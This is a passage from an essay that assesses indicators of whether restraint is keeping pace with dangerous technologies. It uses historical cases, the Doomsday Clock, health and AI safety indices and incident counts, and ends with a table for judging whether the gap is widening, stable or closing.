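In the summer of 1914, most of these indicators would have missed the danger. Armies and their guns had been growing for decades without a general war, and the lack of international arms inspectors was not new. Coverage would have been falsely reassuring, because the great powers had recently signed more rules of war than ever, including the ban on poison gas. Pressure would have given the best warning. German generals feared Russia's growing strength, and in July all the continental powers feared that mobilising a few days late could lose them the war. But pressure had also been high in the crises of 1905 and 1911, which ended peacefully, so relying on it would have produced at least two false alarms.

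Public fear would not have been a useful indicator before the First World War. As Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* argues, hardly anybody before the war expected technology to destroy civilisation, and the idea became common only afterwards. There were exceptions, such as the banker Jan Bloch, who predicted in 1898 that modern rifles and trenches would turn a war between great powers into a ruinous stalemate.

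The essay also lists later fears that did not come true, such as mass starvation in the 1970s, and concludes that the demand for technological apocalypses exceeds the supply. That is a fair warning against treating alarm as a measure of danger. But a prediction of disaster can also fail because people acted on it. The essay counts the replacement of CFCs among the problems that industry proved able to solve, though industry replaced them largely because alarmed governments made it.

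In early 1945 an outsider could not have filled in the panel, because the Manhattan Project was secret. The best public clue was that American and British physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed this in 1942 and wrote to Stalin that they must be working on a bomb. The Franck Report, written by scientists with inside information, predicted the arms race fairly well from the same quantities the panel uses: how soon others could build a bomb, whether any agreement existed and what each side feared. The panel's usefulness depends on what information its users can access, and for AI the most important information is again held inside a few organisations.

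In the ozone case, the gap was visibly closing from the late 1980s, as CFC production fell, more countries joined the Montreal Protocol and the parties kept tightening its deadlines. The size of the ozone hole was a misleading indicator for years, because the chlorine already in the air takes so long to disappear. The hole's average area peaked in 2006, almost two decades after the treaty, so anyone judging by the damage would have concluded that the treaty was failing.

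### Clocks, rankings and counts

The best-known measure is the Doomsday Clock, which the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists has used since 1947 to show how close it thinks humanity is to destroying itself. A board of specialists sets the time after consulting a group that includes eight Nobel laureates. In January 2026 the board moved the clock from 89 to 85 seconds to midnight, the closest it has ever been (Lerner, 2026).

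The board that sets the Doomsday Clock publishes its reasons but no formula for turning them into seconds, so nobody can say whether four seconds is a large change, or how the board would weigh a new treaty against a hotter year. In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, the clock stood at seven minutes, about five times as far from midnight as now. Its defenders can reasonably answer that it tracks lasting conditions and was never meant to follow a crisis day by day, but that means it can't warn of the moments when war is most likely.

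The written statement that accompanies the Doomsday Clock is much more useful than the clock's time. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026) mentions growing arsenals and research towards mirror life, which concern capability. It also cites the approaching end of New START and President Trump's decision to revoke an earlier order on AI safety, which concern restraint, and three regional conflicts involving nuclear powers, which add pressure. A reader can check each of these separately, whereas the clock's time combines them with climate change and the spread of autocracy.

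The Global Health Security Index is meant to avoid such vagueness by scoring 195 countries on published questions about laboratories, plans, hospitals and laws. Its first edition appeared in October 2019, a few months before COVID-19 spread around the world, and ranked the United States first with 83.5 points out of 100. More than a million Americans then died of the disease. New Zealand, ranked 35th, closed its borders and had fewer deaths than usual in 2020. Several early studies found that countries with higher scores reported more deaths per head.

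Those studies were partly misleading, because rich countries have older populations and count their dead more thoroughly. In 2023 Jorge Ledesma and colleagues adjusted for both and found that better-prepared countries tended to have fewer excess deaths. The index was therefore measuring something real, but it covered only what governments had available and did not measure whether leaders would use it or the public would cooperate. Any measure of restraint that counts laws and offices has the same problem.

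AI safety scorecards mostly grade companies on what they publish. The best known is the AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that called for a pause in AI development in 2023. A panel of experts assigns the grades. In the July 2025 edition, the best overall grade was a C+, for Anthropic, and no company got more than a D for its plans to control AI more capable than people. Such grades are useful because they can embarrass a company into releasing a safety policy it had kept private. But a company can improve its grade by writing better documents. If a company earns a C+ two years running while the length of the tasks its models can complete grows tenfold, the gap has probably widened.

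Counts of laws are an even weaker indicator, because they give a rule on labelling campaign advertisements the same weight as one that can take a model off the market. Stanford University's AI Index counted 131 AI-related laws passed by American states in 2024, up from 49 the year before, but many dealt with faked images and would do nothing to stop a cyberattack.

Incident counts can rise while actual harm falls, or the reverse, because they also depend on how many incidents get reported. Suppose AI systems cause 1,000 harmful incidents in one year and 800 in the next, while the share reported rises from 10 per cent to 25 per cent. The recorded number doubles from 100 to 200. For this reason, airlines encourage pilots to report near misses and regard a sudden drop in reports as a bad sign. Incident counts are more informative if the law requires reporting, if analysts adjust for the amount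 of use, and if they track serious harms that are difficult to hide, keeping them separate from minor ones.

### Whether anyone can measure the psychological signs

Nazaretyan's own warning signs, such as a sense of omnipotence and a taste for easy wars, would be valuable to add because he expects them to appear early. But he gave no measure that would let anyone else check his judgment that political intelligence, decisions and even propaganda had all deteriorated in the 1990s.

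Simplified thinking is the easiest of Nazaretyan's signs to measure. In the 1970s the psychologists Peter Suedfeld and Philip Tetlock scored leaders' messages during international crises by how many viewpoints the leaders distinguished and how well they connected them. Scores were lower in crises that ended in war, such as 1914, than in those that ended peacefully, such as 1962. This fits Nazaretyan's claim, but there were only a few crises, and leaders who have already decided to fight may simplify their language to win support. In that case simple language would follow the decision and give much less warning.

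Rising expectations can be measured too. In its world survey, Gallup asks people to rate their present lives from 0 to 10, and then the lives they expect in five years. A country where expected ratings keep rising after present ratings have stopped would fit Nazaretyan's description of a society heading for frustration. Overconfidence is harder to measure, but researchers could ask officials and voters how long a possible war would last and how many soldiers it would kill, and compare their answers with those of independent forecasters.

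No one has shown that any of these measures can predict a catastrophe. To find out, researchers would have to set the danger level in advance and count the false alarms. Until someone does that, the psychological signs are better treated as a subject for research than as part of the panel of indicators.

### Judging the direction

The gap is stable when restraint improves about as fast as capability grows, so rules that stay the same while the technology advances are a sign of widening and belong in the first column of the table below. A single reading is weak evidence, and two or three years of data in the same direction are much stronger. Simply adding up the rows would be misleading, because a failure of mutual verification can outweigh several good readings elsewhere.

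Most indicators with usable data show the gap for frontier AI widening, as models are improving faster and attacks are getting cheaper. The EU's new enforcement powers are the main change in the other direction. For nuclear weapons, the number of capable actors is stable, but the rules and inspections have deteriorated. The ozone gap is still closing, although the monitoring network is shrinking.

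| Indicator | Widening | Stable | Closing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling time | Shortens, while rules take as long as before | Steady, and rules keep pace | Lengthens, or rules arrive within fewer doublings |
| Cost of a harmful use | Falls faster than defences improve | Falls in step with better defences | Rises, because defences improve faster |
| Number of capable actors | Grows faster than the risk from each one falls | Growth and falling risk cancel out | Falls, or grows more slowly than the risk from each one falls |
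| Lag | Longer than for the previous comparable danger, in doublings | About the same | Shorter |
| Coverage | New actors appear outside the rules | Rules expand with the number of actors | Most capable actors come under rules that someone enforces |
| Inspection | Work grows while budgets or access shrink | Budgets and access match the work | Inspectors reach more sites and more conclusions |
| Time to correct a breach | Planted violations go unnoticed for longer | Little change | Inspectors find them sooner and governments act |
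| Backlog | Serious flaws arrive faster than repairs | Repairs match discoveries | Repairs exceed discoveries |
| Lapsed rules | Important rules end without a replacement | Equivalent rules replace them | Stronger rules replace them |
| Cost of waiting | A short pause costs an actor its position | A pause is costly but bearable | Rivals share the cost, or a safer substitute removes it |
| Mutual verification | Inspections stop or audits lose access | Existing checks continue | Rivals accept each other's evidence |
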